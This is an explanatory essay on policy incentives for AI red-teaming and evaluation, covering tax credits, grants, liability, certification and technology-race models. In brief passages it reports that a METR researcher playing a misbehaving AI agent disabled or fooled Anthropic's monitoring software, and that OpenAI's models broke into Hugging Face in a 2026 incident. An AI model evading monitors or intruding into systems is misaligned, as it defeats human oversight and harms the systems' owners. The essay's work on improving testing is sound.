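# Policy incentives for investment in AI red-teaming and evaluation

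## Why AI developers test less than the public would want

Policy incentives for AI testing are measures that give companies a reason to test their AI systems more thoroughly than they otherwise would. Examples include tax credits, purchasing preferences, legal protection for testers and public prizes. These exist alongside two older tools, rules that require companies to test and lawsuits that make them pay for harm. The case for incentives depends on the claim that a company acting in its own interest will do some testing, but less than the people exposed to its products would choose.

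A policy may lead developers to test more without making their tests honest or competent, and even competent testing reduces harm only if somebody acts on the results.

### What testers do

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. *Red-teaming* is evaluation in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the system fail or cause harm. The *developer* is the company that builds and releases the system. A *third-party evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests the developer's systems or checks its safety practices.

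In most evaluations, researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. If a system turns out to be very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may make the public version decline certain tasks. If it lies, or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Ideally the developer then fixes the problem and tests again before deciding whether to release.

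Red-teaming has no settled definition in practice. Rehse, Valet and Walter use the term broadly in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, an April 2024 policy brief from the German economic research centre ZEW. They include both hostile prompts and simulated attacks on the model itself, such as altering its internal parameters or stealing it. They treat red-teaming as a way to produce information, and ask what information a regulator could use. Since a language model accepts any combination of letters, numbers and symbols, no amount of testing can rule out a fault. Testers can, however, measure how much money or skill it takes to draw a given unwanted behaviour out of a model in a given setting.

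Rehse and colleagues would divide the work among four parties to get an unbiased measurement. Red-teamers attack the model, and validators judge whether the output is unwanted and how severe it is. An independent organiser recruits both groups and runs the infrastructure, while the developer supplies the model and takes no other role. Red-teamers earn more for findings that are more severe or more novel, and the novelty bonus keeps a large group of testers from all submitting the same trick. When the brief appeared, by contrast, red-teamers in developers' internal exercises often graded their own success, and the developer chose both the reward scheme and the findings to report, which made cherry-picking easier.

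Developers run evaluations in-house, and a small group of outside organisations also runs them. These include specialists, mostly nonprofits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and larger accounting and auditing firms such as Accenture (CNBC, 2026). Governments also have testing bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

### What testing costs, and who pays for it

The most detailed account of a large outside assessment is METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies use them. Its staff used six benchmarks, set the models eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's infrastructure) and studied incidents the companies had reported privately. One researcher, working inside Anthropic and playing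 the part of a misbehaving AI agent, disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR adds that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

A single exercise of this kind takes little staff time. According to METR's *Updates*, the organisation's running list of publications, the work on Anthropic's monitoring took one person three weeks, and a similar exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks. A standing presence requires more resources. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, retelling a TechCrunch report, describes six researchers with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Developers also bear some of the computing cost, as METR discloses that companies have given it model access and tokens, the units of text they use to measure usage.

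Delaying a release can easily cost more than the testing itself. As a hypothetical example, if a new model would earn $1m of profit a day, waiting two weeks for test results would cost $14m, many times the pay of a few researchers over the same period.

Outside evaluators are tiny compared with the companies they examine. CNBC reports that METR, one such evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time staff and, according to its tax filing, received $13.6m in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71m raised over the previous six months. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the two figures do not give a growth rate. The leading developers have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people, according to CNBC. METR's $71m is about a third of one percent of $20bn, the low end of that range.

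METR's money comes from donors. In October 2024 RAND (2024) announced that the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding initiative, had committed about $38m to a joint RAND and METR programme of evaluation research. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its own share at about $17m. A year later, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) was still asking for sums on the order of $5m for each of its three main lines of work. METR's main constraint has since shifted from money to hiring. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite its new funds. If few people can do the work, a public subsidy will at first raise their pay more than it raises the number of tests.

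Companies readily pay for evaluations that help them improve and sell a product. LMArena runs a platform on which users compare the performance of AI models, and sells evaluation services to developers and other companies. It reports that it raised $150m in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7bn, and that its annualised run rate passed $30m less than four months after it launched its first commercial product (LMArena, 2026). Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks of performance on industry tasks, announced a $40m round in August 2026. Philanthropists, by contrast, pay for much of the work on catastrophic risk. This contrast is only suggestive, because METR sometimes declines payment. For example, it took none from OpenAI for its work on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

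### Why a developer stops short

The most obvious reason is that most of the harm a good test prevents would fall on other people. If a system helps a fraudster, the victims lose their savings, while the developer loses some reputation and perhaps some customers or a lawsuit. The developer therefore weighs the cost of testing against only its own share of the harm.

What one developer learns from testing can also help its rivals. Rehse and colleagues point out that AI models often resemble one another or build on one another, so a red-teamer who has learned to break one can use that skill on others. A developer that pays to discover an attack and then publishes it does part of its rivals' testing. If it keeps the attack secret, rivals must pay to discover it themselves. Shared tools have the same problem because everyone gains from them but nobody in particular wants to fund them. This helps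 explain why a philanthropic fund paid RAND and METR to build evaluation methods for all developers to use.

Competition makes delaying a release for testing more expensive than it needs to be. A developer that waits two weeks while its competitors release on schedule may permanently lose customers. If they all waited two weeks, none would lose ground to the others. A company can therefore want more testing across the industry but still be unwilling to delay its own releases unless its competitors do the same.

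Developers also test less because buyers cannot tell a thorough test from a cursory one, and specialists have trouble too. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. If one developer spends a hundred times as much on red-teaming as another, both can still advertise it as extensive and charge the same price.

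Finally, a developer that finds a fault has to fix it, delay the release, disclose it, or release the system with a record on file that it knew about the fault. That record would help a plaintiff much more than the absence of any test records. Because these burdens arise only when a test finds a fault, they discourage developers from running the tests most likely to find one.

Developers still do some testing. Anthropic and OpenAI both expanded their work with third-party evaluators after a series of incidents in 2026, as one would expect once misbehaving systems had begun to hurt the companies themselves. The reasons above predict a shortfall in testing but not its size.

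### A model of the decision

One inequality holds most of these considerations together. A developer runs a test if

p(L − D) + R > c − s

where p is the chance that the test finds a fault, L the loss the developer itself avoids by finding it, D the cost of knowing about the fault, R any reward for testing, c the cost of the test (delay included) and s any subsidy.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a test costs $3m and has a 2% chance of finding a serious fault. Finding the fault would save the developer $100m but create $20m of costs that come with knowing about it. If the fault went unnoticed, society as a whole, including the developer, would lose $500m. The expected value of the test is therefore $10m to society (2% of $500m) but only $1.6m to the developer (2% of $80m). The developer won't run the test, even though its value to society exceeds its cost.

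| Policy (invented figures) | Developer's gain | Developer's cost | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6m | $3.0m | $1.4m |
| 25% subsidy | $1.6m | $2.25m | $0.65m |
| D removed | $2.0m | $3.0m | $1.0m |
| 25% subsidy and D removed | $2.0m | $2.25m | $0.25m |

Even together, the two policies are not enough to get the developer to run this test. A subsidy alone would have to exceed 47% of the cost, or 33% without D, and a reward alone would have to exceed $1.4m. Developers and tests vary, so a modest incentive will change the decision only where the developer was already close to testing.

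Each policy tool affects particular terms. Tax credits and grants raise s. Market privileges for completing tests and preferences in government purchasing raise R, as do public ratings if customers favour well-rated products. Legal protection for people who find and report faults lowers D. Insurance turns part of L from a possible future loss into a premium due this year, and a discount for tested systems raises R. Rules on how evaluators are chosen and paid affect p, because an evaluator afraid of losing a client has a reason to test less thoroughly. Government institutes that test for free lower c, and may raise p if their staff are good. Bounties and prizes raise p by paying outsiders to look for faults. Fines and liability, the conventional tools, raise L.

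The developer also chooses p in the inequality, because it chooses which test to run. A box-ticking test might cost $0.2m and have a 0.1% chance of finding the same fault. A payment of $1.5m for any completed test would leave the developer $0.1m ahead if it runs the full test and $1.38m ahead if it runs the box-ticking one, so it will choose the box-ticking one. A subsidy of half the cost works better in this example, because the developer again comes out $0.1m ahead with the full test but loses $0.02m with the box-ticking one. But a subsidy tied to spending tempts companies to relabel existing or unrelated spending as the kind that qualifies.

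Rehse and colleagues would charge developers the cost c of independent red-teaming, much as companies pay for their own financial audits, with help for start-ups and small firms. They argue that if the organiser pays red-teamers for each fault they find and bills the developer, a developer that has tested well beforehand pays less. The arrangement leaves evaluators dependent on the companies they examine, and the rules for choosing and paying evaluators have to solve that problem.

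### How far customers' demand goes

Customers put some pressure on developers to test, and in principle that pressure could be enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) uses game theory to work out how much it achieves. In its model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, it damages the agency's reputation but doesn't directly harm the provider. The provider still has a motive to invest in safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

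Events run in a fixed order. The provider decides how much to invest, the firms bargain with it over fees, each firm decides how much further safety training to do itself, and then the firms compete for consumers. Investment here means data for safety training, which red-teaming can supply. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data and k the firm's own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, expresses how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's particular task; b is the size of the avoidable accident cost, and β sets how fast that cost falls as data accumulates. Each firm tops up the provider's effort until the total reaches a target that suits its own profits. If the provider does more, the firms do correspondingly less.

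Competition leads each firm to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, partly because a safer product takes business from rivals. The provider may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value that its work creates for the firms. For example, if the provider charges a flat subscription, holds half the bargaining power, and ρ is one half, the paper's formulas imply that it collects a quarter of the data that the industry would jointly want from it, as long as the firms are still topping up. Total safety does not fall in that case, because the firms make up the difference, but they pay several times over for work that the provider could have done once.

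An audit that holds the provider to a minimum level of investment never lowers the total, but because the firms top up what the provider does, a moderate minimum mostly replaces their own spending. Fines for accidents raise the firms' target and cut everyone's profits. Subsidies can raise both investment and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. While the firms are still topping up, a subsidy raises total safety only if it goes to them; once the provider does everything, it must go to the provider. If minimum standards or audits are strict enough, firms give up the technology or the provider leaves the market. Moving a share of existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms.

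Tsoy acknowledges that the analysis leaves out catastrophic risk, assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly through effective audits, and treats the firms as identical. It also assumes that the firms can see how much the provider has invested, so it doesn't account for buyers' ignorance, and it attaches no cost to discovering a fault. Within those limits, the result is mildly encouraging, because customers will push for fewer of the errors that embarrass them. But a travel agency has little reason to pay extra so that the same model will refuse to help somebody attack a hospital.

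### Why charging for harm can fail

Economists usually address this kind of problem with a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the damage done to others. In the inequality above, the tax would raise L from $100m to the full $500m. The developer's gain from testing would then be 2% of $480m, or $9.6m. This is more than the test's $3m cost, so the developer would run it.

That works if the developer agrees about the 2%. Suppose it believes the chance is 0.2%. The same charge now makes the test worth $0.96m to it, and it releases without testing. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proves a general version of this. In its model, a developer can release a system to everyone at once, or try it first on a limited group of users, learn something about its harms, and then decide. When the developer and society hold the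 same beliefs, billing the developer for actual damage leads to the best choice for society. When the developer is more optimistic, it expects a smaller bill than society does and releases too freely. Limited liability makes this worse, because the developer ignores any damage beyond what it can pay.

The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, based on an estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a charge must be adjusted for the developer's beliefs, including how much the developer expects to learn from a trial. Under the correct formula, optimistic developers pay more than pessimistic ones. Since nobody can inspect a company's beliefs, every developer has a reason to claim to be pessimistic in order to pay less.

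The proposed solution has two stages. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator caps the number of users in a first trial period, balancing what can be learned from the trial against the harm it may cause. Once the results are public, the regulator either permits full release or orders withdrawal. It does not need to know what the developer believes at either stage.

According to a footnote in the paper, a subsidy can produce the same result as a mandate if it is reserved for developers that choose the right size of trial and is large enough to move even the most optimistic of them. A charge that rises in proportion to use fails. A reward tied to the test itself avoids much of this problem. In the invented example, a developer that believes in a 2% chance needs a reward of more than $1.4m and one that believes in 0.2% needs more than $2.84m, so $3m moves them both. Because the public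 doesn't know what each developer believes, it overpays the more worried ones.

The model fits AI evaluation only loosely. Its trials are limited releases to real people and are assumed to have no fixed cost. The paper mentions red-teaming but leaves it out of the model for simplicity. Its example of such a trial is Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which no regulator had ordered. In the model, a developer that runs a trial releases the system to more users than society would like, so undertesting occurs only when a developer skips the trial. The paper also evaluates every outcome using the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is wrong about the risks, the two-stage policy will hold back useful systems just as reliably as it holds back dangerous ones.

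## Tax credits and grants for testing

A tax credit lets a developer that has paid for testing subtract a fixed share of the cost from its tax bill. A deduction is worth less because it only reduces taxable income. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, a $10m deduction saves a company $2.1m, while a $10m credit saves it $10m. A grant is a direct payment, usually for a project that officials have approved in advance. Credits and grants both raise s, the subsidy in the inequality above, so they mostly lead developers to run tests that were already nearly worth running.

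### A 25% credit on safety and security research

Two American proposals would apply tax credits to AI safety. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the more detailed and proposes a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before and publish its findings, redacted where security requires. It would also have to maintain a public responsible scaling policy, which sets out how the company assesses its models' risks and what it will do about them. The US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit, which would lapse after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

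The eight qualifying fields are security, safety, governance, fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. Evaluation is not one of them, so a developer could earn the credit for years without doing any additional testing. Red-teaming would probably count under security, which covers protection against adversarial attacks, or under safety, which covers robustness.

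The memo leaves open whether the 25% applies to all qualifying spending or only to the increase. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, gives an example that settles it. A fictional developer with $40m of qualifying spending receives 25% of the full $40m, or $10m. The formula is therefore

C = 0.25 × Q if Q > Q₋₁, and C = 0 otherwise

where C is the credit, Q is this year's qualifying spending and Q₋₁ is last year's. (Haykel also calls the $10m "tax-exempt", which would make it a deduction worth $2.1m. The rest of the proposal describes a credit, so the larger figure is presumably the intended one.)

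The credit pays for existing research as well as new research, although Haykel argues that the condition on last year's spending prevents this. Suppose qualifying spending rises from $100m to $120m. The credit costs the state $30m, of which $25m pays for spending at last year's level. Even if the credit caused the whole increase, the state would pay $1.50 for each additional dollar of research. A 25% credit on the increase alone would cost $5m, or 25 cents per additional dollar.

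The formula also creates a cliff, because a developer gets the full credit if it spends a dollar more than last year but nothing if it spends the same amount. A company with a $100m budget could raise it by a dollar each year and collect about $25m annually until the credit lapsed.

A developer that did much more testing in one year would lose more credit than it gained. Suppose this company adds a single $20m red-teaming exercise and then returns to its usual budget. Its credit rises by $5m in the year of the exercise, but the next year it loses the whole $25m credit because its spending has fallen. The exercise therefore costs the company $40m.

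### Why a moving baseline weakens the credit

Paying only for the increase looks like the obvious repair, but it leaves a second problem. If the baseline is always last year's spending, every dollar that a developer spends now raises the baseline for next year. The dollar earns 25 cents this year and costs the developer 25 cents of credit a year later. At a discount rate of 10%, losing 25 cents next year is equivalent to losing 22.7 cents today, so the developer gains about 2.3 cents. In general, the real rate of the credit is

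c × d/(1 + d)

where c is the advertised rate and d the discount rate. A permanent increase in spending does no better. It earns 25 cents once, in return for a dollar of spending every year from then on, which again comes to about 2.3 cents per dollar.

In the previous section's invented example, a 25% subsidy reduced the cost of a $3m test to $2.25m. An incremental credit at the same rate with a moving baseline reduces it only to $2.93m, assuming the developer's spending rises every year. If the developer expects to cut its spending next year anyway, or if the credit is in its last year, the developer has no future credit to lose and keeps the full 25 cents on each extra dollar.

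This gives companies a reason to bunch their spending. A developer that spends $100m every year never earns an incremental credit. One that alternates between $50m and $150m spends the same on average but collects $25m every second year.

Congress could avoid this by fixing the baseline permanently, for example at the developer's average spending in the three years before the law passed. Each additional dollar would then earn the full 25 cents. But a fixed baseline goes out of date in a fast-growing industry. If a company's spending grows by 50% a year from a baseline of $100m, it reaches $759m after five years, and 87% of that spending qualifies for the credit even if the credit caused none of the growth. New companies have no past spending, so they would need a separate rule.

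### Credits for customers, and taking credits back

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel start from the claim that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. They argue that American politicians will resist rules that burden only American companies in a race with China, but that a tax credit can avoid this resistance because it makes safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable. Their plan combines a credit for safety research, an incentive for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Their earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also included tax penalties that would increase if a company failed to comply.

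A credit for customers of certified AI systems would reward a result instead of subsidizing an expense. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a 10% credit per token. Certification would cover qualities that the market doesn't fully price, such as resistance to adversarial inputs and safeguards against autonomous misuse, and officials would update the criteria once or twice a year. Arbel cites as a precedent the American tax advantage for energy-efficient goods, which led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign their products. A credit for buyers would likewise give foreign AI developers that American law cannot easily regulate a reason to meet the criteria.

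A customer credit raises R, the reward for testing in the inequality, because the developer of a certified system can charge more or sell more. But the credit's cost depends on how much people use AI and has little to do with how much testing costs. For example, if customers spent $50bn a year on certified systems, a 10% credit would cost $5bn, even if all the tests behind the certificates cost $200m. Once every large developer has a certificate, the credit no longer favours one over another, but the state goes on paying. A credit per token would also encourage people to use more AI, because it offsets fees per token, which reduce how much firms use a system in Tsoy's model of the market, while flat subscriptions do not.

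Recapture increases L, the loss that a developer avoids by finding a fault. A company that expects to repay $25m of credits after a serious failure has an extra $25m incentive to prevent one. But if a bad test result triggers repayment, recapture raises D, the cost of knowing about a fault. A trigger based on actual harm, or on hiding a known fault, would not raise D.

Arbel calls these rewards, along with government purchasing and awards, "catalytic regulation." Arbel argues that such measures can pass during a deregulatory period and produce the standards that a later mandate would need. Courts could also treat the practices developers adopt as evidence of reasonable care in negligence cases. This is plausible. Arbel also describes the measures as low-cost, but whether that is true of a credit depends on how much extra testing it buys.

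### What a credit for clinical trials achieved

The closest precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies an income tax credit of 50% of the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases. Companies had neglected these diseases, and by 1982 regulators had approved only 36 drugs for them in total. From 1984, a disease counted as rare if it affected fewer than 200,000 Americans.

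Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, counted new trials from 1981 to 1994 for 1,023 rare diseases and for 148 uncommon diseases that were too widespread to qualify under the Orphan Drug Act. The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the changes in the two groups to remove trends common to both. New trials for rare diseases rose 68% more than they would have without the Act. The increase was 182% in the first three years and fell by more than half after that. The number of rare diseases with a new trial rose from 61 in three years before the Act to 111 in the three years after it.

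Much of the early rush probably came from drugs that companies had already discovered and shelved. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), the published version, reports that the rise lasted for the more common of the rare diseases but not for the rarest. Yin's explanation is that a credit lowers a company's costs but leaves its revenue unchanged. When a drug has very few possible buyers, even a half-price trial loses money. A reward that raises revenue, such as the extra months of market exclusivity that American law grants for testing medicines on children, is not limited in the same way. This implies that a credit for AI testing will do least for the tests that no customer would pay for, including many tests for catastrophic risk.

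Companies also redefined rare diseases. If a disease affected slightly more than 200,000 people, a company could define a subgroup of patients small enough to qualify and then sell the drug to everyone with the disease. Yin found more trials for subgroups of diseases just above the limit, and few for subgroups of diseases that already qualified, as one would expect if the credit was the motive. Doctors also prescribed these drugs far more often than the number of officially eligible patients would explain. Yin estimated that about 25% of the trials the Act generated were for diseases that companies had subdivided this way. Companies would have run at least 10% anyway under another name. According to *The US Orphan Drug Act*, a later critical review, companies also revived at least 14 discontinued products as orphan drugs.

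The tax credit may not account for all the additional trials either. The Act also gave seven years of market exclusivity, research grants, advice on trial design and, by 2008, a fee waiver worth $1m per application. The Scientist's *The Orphan Drug Act Turns 25* reports that drug makers commonly cite exclusivity as the most important incentive. Yin disagrees, and leaves exclusivity out of the analysis because it protects a drug less broadly than the patents most orphan drugs already had. The comparison between rare and non-rare diseases can't separate the effects of these incentives, since rare diseases got all of them at once. It also relies on only three years of data from before the change.

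A drug company also needed the Food and Drug Administration to accept its trial before it could sell the drug, so a cheap, badly run trial was of little use to it. The tax authority could therefore leave the quality of the tests to the drug regulator. A tax credit for AI testing would not, on its own, provide a regulator to check the tests.

### Real research and relabelled research

Economists have studied tax credits for general research much more closely than credits for testing. The American Economic Association's *Innovation output* (2023) describes their long-standing worry that companies relabel existing projects or expand only their worst ones. Spending figures alone can't resolve this worry, because relabeling also raises reported spending.

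*Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) examined patents as well as research. Britain gave more generous tax relief to companies below a certain size, and then changed the size limit. The paper used a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms just below the new limit with firms just above it, which should have been alike in everything except how much relief they got. The firms that got the more generous relief did more research and obtained more patents, even after adjustment for patent quality, and the effects lasted up to seven years. Other firms working on similar technologies also became more innovative. Relabelling existing spending as research would not have produced patents, so much of the additional research was real.

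The 2016 working paper *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* found that firms responded strongly to Britain's tax relief for research. A 1% fall in the after-tax cost of research led firms to do about 2.6% more of it, an elasticity of about 2.6. The paper estimates that British business research would have been about 10% lower between 2006 and 2011 without the relief.

Chinese firms responded to a tax incentive for research partly by doing more research and partly by changing their accounting. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme that cuts the tax rate on all of a firm's income to 15% if its research spending passes a set share of its revenue. Before 2008 the threshold was 5% and the ordinary rate for domestic firms was 33%. From 2008 the thresholds were 3%, 4% and 6% for large, medium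 and small firms, and the general rate was 25%. Firms clustered just above the thresholds. In 2011 the programme raised reported research spending by 25% at large firms, 17% at medium ones and 10% at small ones.

Chinese firms record research as an administrative expense, and the tax data show other administrative expenses separately. These other expenses dropped sharply at exactly the point where firms qualified, which suggests that firms had relabelled ordinary costs as research. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimate that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled.

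Their simulations compare this all-or-nothing design with an ordinary credit that pays a percentage of every firm's research spending. The ordinary credit is more effective when relabelling is rare, but a threshold may work better when it is common, because fewer firms claim and inspectors can watch each one more closely. That advantage matters less for frontier AI, which has so few developers that the tax authority could inspect them all under either design.

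But the inspectors would have trouble telling safety testing from product testing. Before a release, a developer may measure how well its model finds flaws in software. The company learns from the result both how dangerous the model is and how useful it would be to programmers, and the test takes the same staff and computers for either purpose. Arbel concedes that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability, and relies on attestation and audits to distinguish safety work from other research. Arbel also argues that companies already have enough reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy to it.

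That answer doesn't deal with relabelling, because a developer can relabel work without diverting any money. Suppose a developer spent $40m on qualifying research last year and does the same work this year, but reclassifies $20m of product testing as safety work. Under the 25% proposal, its reported spending rises to $60m, it meets the condition on growth, and it collects $15m. Without the reclassification, it would have collected nothing. This is rational if the paperwork costs less than $15m and the company thinks an audit is unlikely to catch it. A list of specific eligible tests, with the raw results open to inspection, would leave less room for relabelling than eight broad fields of research.

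### Do rich developers need the money?

Arbel argues that a safety tax credit would influence where research directors at leading AI developers send their next team of engineers, even though these companies can easily afford another red-team exercise and the credit looks like a gift. Arbel compares it to the Orphan Drug Act, which changed which projects pharmaceutical companies funded next, although they already had plenty of money. As an example of a shortfall that lack of money didn't cause, Arbel cites OpenAI, which publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, according to the essay, gave it 1% to 2%.

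The reply's logic is right, because the inequality doesn't depend on the developer's wealth. A rich company will still decline a test that costs it $3m and brings it $1.6m, and a large enough subsidy will change its decision. But the British evidence gives less reason to expect this to happen often. The large effects came mainly from firms that had difficulty raising money, so the elasticity estimated on them can't simply be applied to OpenAI or Google. *Firms' R&D investments increase innovation*, a statement from VATT, the Finnish research institute where one of the authors works, concludes that smaller firms should get a larger deduction.

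The cost of a credit is very sensitive to this number. Suppose a developer would spend $100m on testing without any help, and the government introduces a 25% credit on the total:

| Elasticity | Extra testing | Cost to the state | Cost per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (the British estimate) | $111m | $53m | $0.47 |
| 0.5 (invented) | $15m | $29m | $1.87 |
| 0.2 (invented) | $6m | $26m | $4.47 |

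Even the case in the bottom row could be worthwhile if testing prevents enough harm. In the earlier example, a $3m test was worth $10m to society. But when each extra dollar of testing costs the government $4.47, it would do better to pay for the tests itself.

Several features of the AI industry suggest that a tax credit would increase testing only a little. The largest cost of a test may be delay, and a credit on research spending doesn't cover lost sales. If a test costs $1m in staff and computing and holds up $14m of profit, a 25% credit reduces the total from $15m to $14.75m, a cut of less than 2%. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, so part of the money would go into higher pay. A developer that makes losses owes no income tax, so it can't use an ordinary credit. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the state pays the company in cash, or letting companies sell it to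 others that owe tax.

A credit aimed at small AI companies would fit the evidence better, because they are more likely to be short of money and the same sum covers a larger share of their testing. Small companies don't usually build the most powerful systems, though, so the credit would produce more additional testing per dollar, but on systems where there is less to find.

### Subsidies in a race

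So far the argument has taken each developer alone. If several of them are racing to build the same technology, a subsidy can also change the race. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Performance and safety follow the equations

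p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

where X_p and X_s are the computing power that goes to each, and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. A and B are constants, while α and β say how fast safety and performance improve with more computing. The exponent θ says how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

If computing becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both amounts, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16%, even though the developer has doubled its safety budget. If θ is 0.5 instead, the odds rise by 19%. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes the outcome less safe exactly when θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured θ for the systems that matter most, so we can't tell from the model which case applies.

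Subsidizing only one developer can also backfire. A modest subsidy may speed up the recipient and push its rivals to cut corners. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect, because the rivals can no longer compete and the recipient has room to be careful. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, so they have not been proved to hold in general.

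These results are about computing for any purpose, and a credit limited to safety work should do better. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of follow-up work by the same three researchers, reports that subsidies restricted to safety research promote safety more than general ones. But the restriction is hard to enforce completely. If a developer would have spent $100m on safety anyway, a 25% credit gives it $25m that it can put into performance. The resulting faster race could cancel part of the credit's benefit, though the summary doesn't estimate how much.

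The same researchers find that certification can be significantly more effective than a safety-only subsidy, both in its cost and in the safety it produces. An auditor examines each developer's spending plan and certifies it if the plan will reach a set level of safety. The developer then gets a subsidy on all its spending. Certification depends on the level of safety the developer will reach after it receives the money, so a company can't qualify on its past record and then use the subsidy to race. Developers also have no reason to relabel other costs as safety spending, since the subsidy covers both. Penalties for developers that fail certification can also be significantly more effective than a safety-only subsidy. Developers might even welcome them, because each could be careful without falling behind if it knew that its rivals had to be careful too.

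*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) reaches a related result with a different model of a technology race. In several scenarios, rewarding developers that follow safety measures speeds up development and still leads them to make safe choices. This makes rewards attractive to a government that wants both speed and safety, but less so if speed is itself a danger.

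In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers that each put half of their computing power into more capable models and 5% into safety research, with an assumed 75% chance of a catastrophe. If a rule raises every developer's safety share to 25%, the chance falls to 53.6%. If a common rule slows their capability research instead, the chance falls to 4.1%. Five times as much computing for safety makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast in this model, because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing and the rest has diminishing returns. The 75% comes from another group's scenario, and different assumptions would change the other figures. A tax credit that persuaded companies to multiply their safety budgets by five would be an extraordinary success, but the risk in this example would still be above one half.

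Certification has a weakness that none of these models includes. The auditor in the model can tell how safe a developer will be, but actual evaluators struggle to say what a test result means outside the test. A certificate worth hundreds of millions of dollars also gives a developer a strong reason to train its system for the certification tests.

### Where grants do better

A grant can be much cheaper than a tax credit when the government knows which test it wants. Take the hypothetical $3m test again, which brings the developer $1.6m, and suppose the developer already spends $97m on other tests. With a 25% credit, the developer still wouldn't run this test. A 50% credit is enough, but it applies to all $100m of testing and costs the government $50m. A grant of slightly more than $1.4m for this test would have the same effect.

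A grant lets officials choose the testing method. They can require a particular test, ask for the raw results, and withhold the final payment until they have seen them. Grants also reach developers that owe no tax. The Orphan Drug Act combined its tax credit with grants that paid part of the cost of clinical research, and added free advice on designing trials.

Officials must decide which tests would not happen without a subsidy, but only the developer knows this, and it gains by describing every test as unaffordable. The Orphan Drug Act initially had the same problem, because until 1984 a company had to show that its drug would be unprofitable. According to Yin, the difficulty and cost of proving this were blamed for drug makers' negligible response. Congress then switched to the limit of 200,000 patients, which was much easier to check. This made applications simpler, but companies started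 to subdivide diseases to get under the limit.

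## Market privileges in return for finished tests

A government can also reward a company after it finishes a test, using a privilege instead of money. For example, it can let the company sell a product for longer without competition, or give it a faster official decision. In the inequality above, such a privilege raises R, the reward for testing.

Most of the evidence comes from American drug regulation. Extra months of market protection led companies to run hundreds of trials in children. Vouchers for a faster drug review can sell for more than $100m, but there is little evidence that they cause new research.

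### How the pediatric exclusivity programme works

Historically, only about a quarter of the drugs on the American market had enough data on children to support instructions on dose, safety or efficacy, according to *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007). In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encouraged companies to collect more data but neither required nor rewarded new studies, and companies ran very few. Congress created a reward for these studies in 1997 and extended it in 2002.

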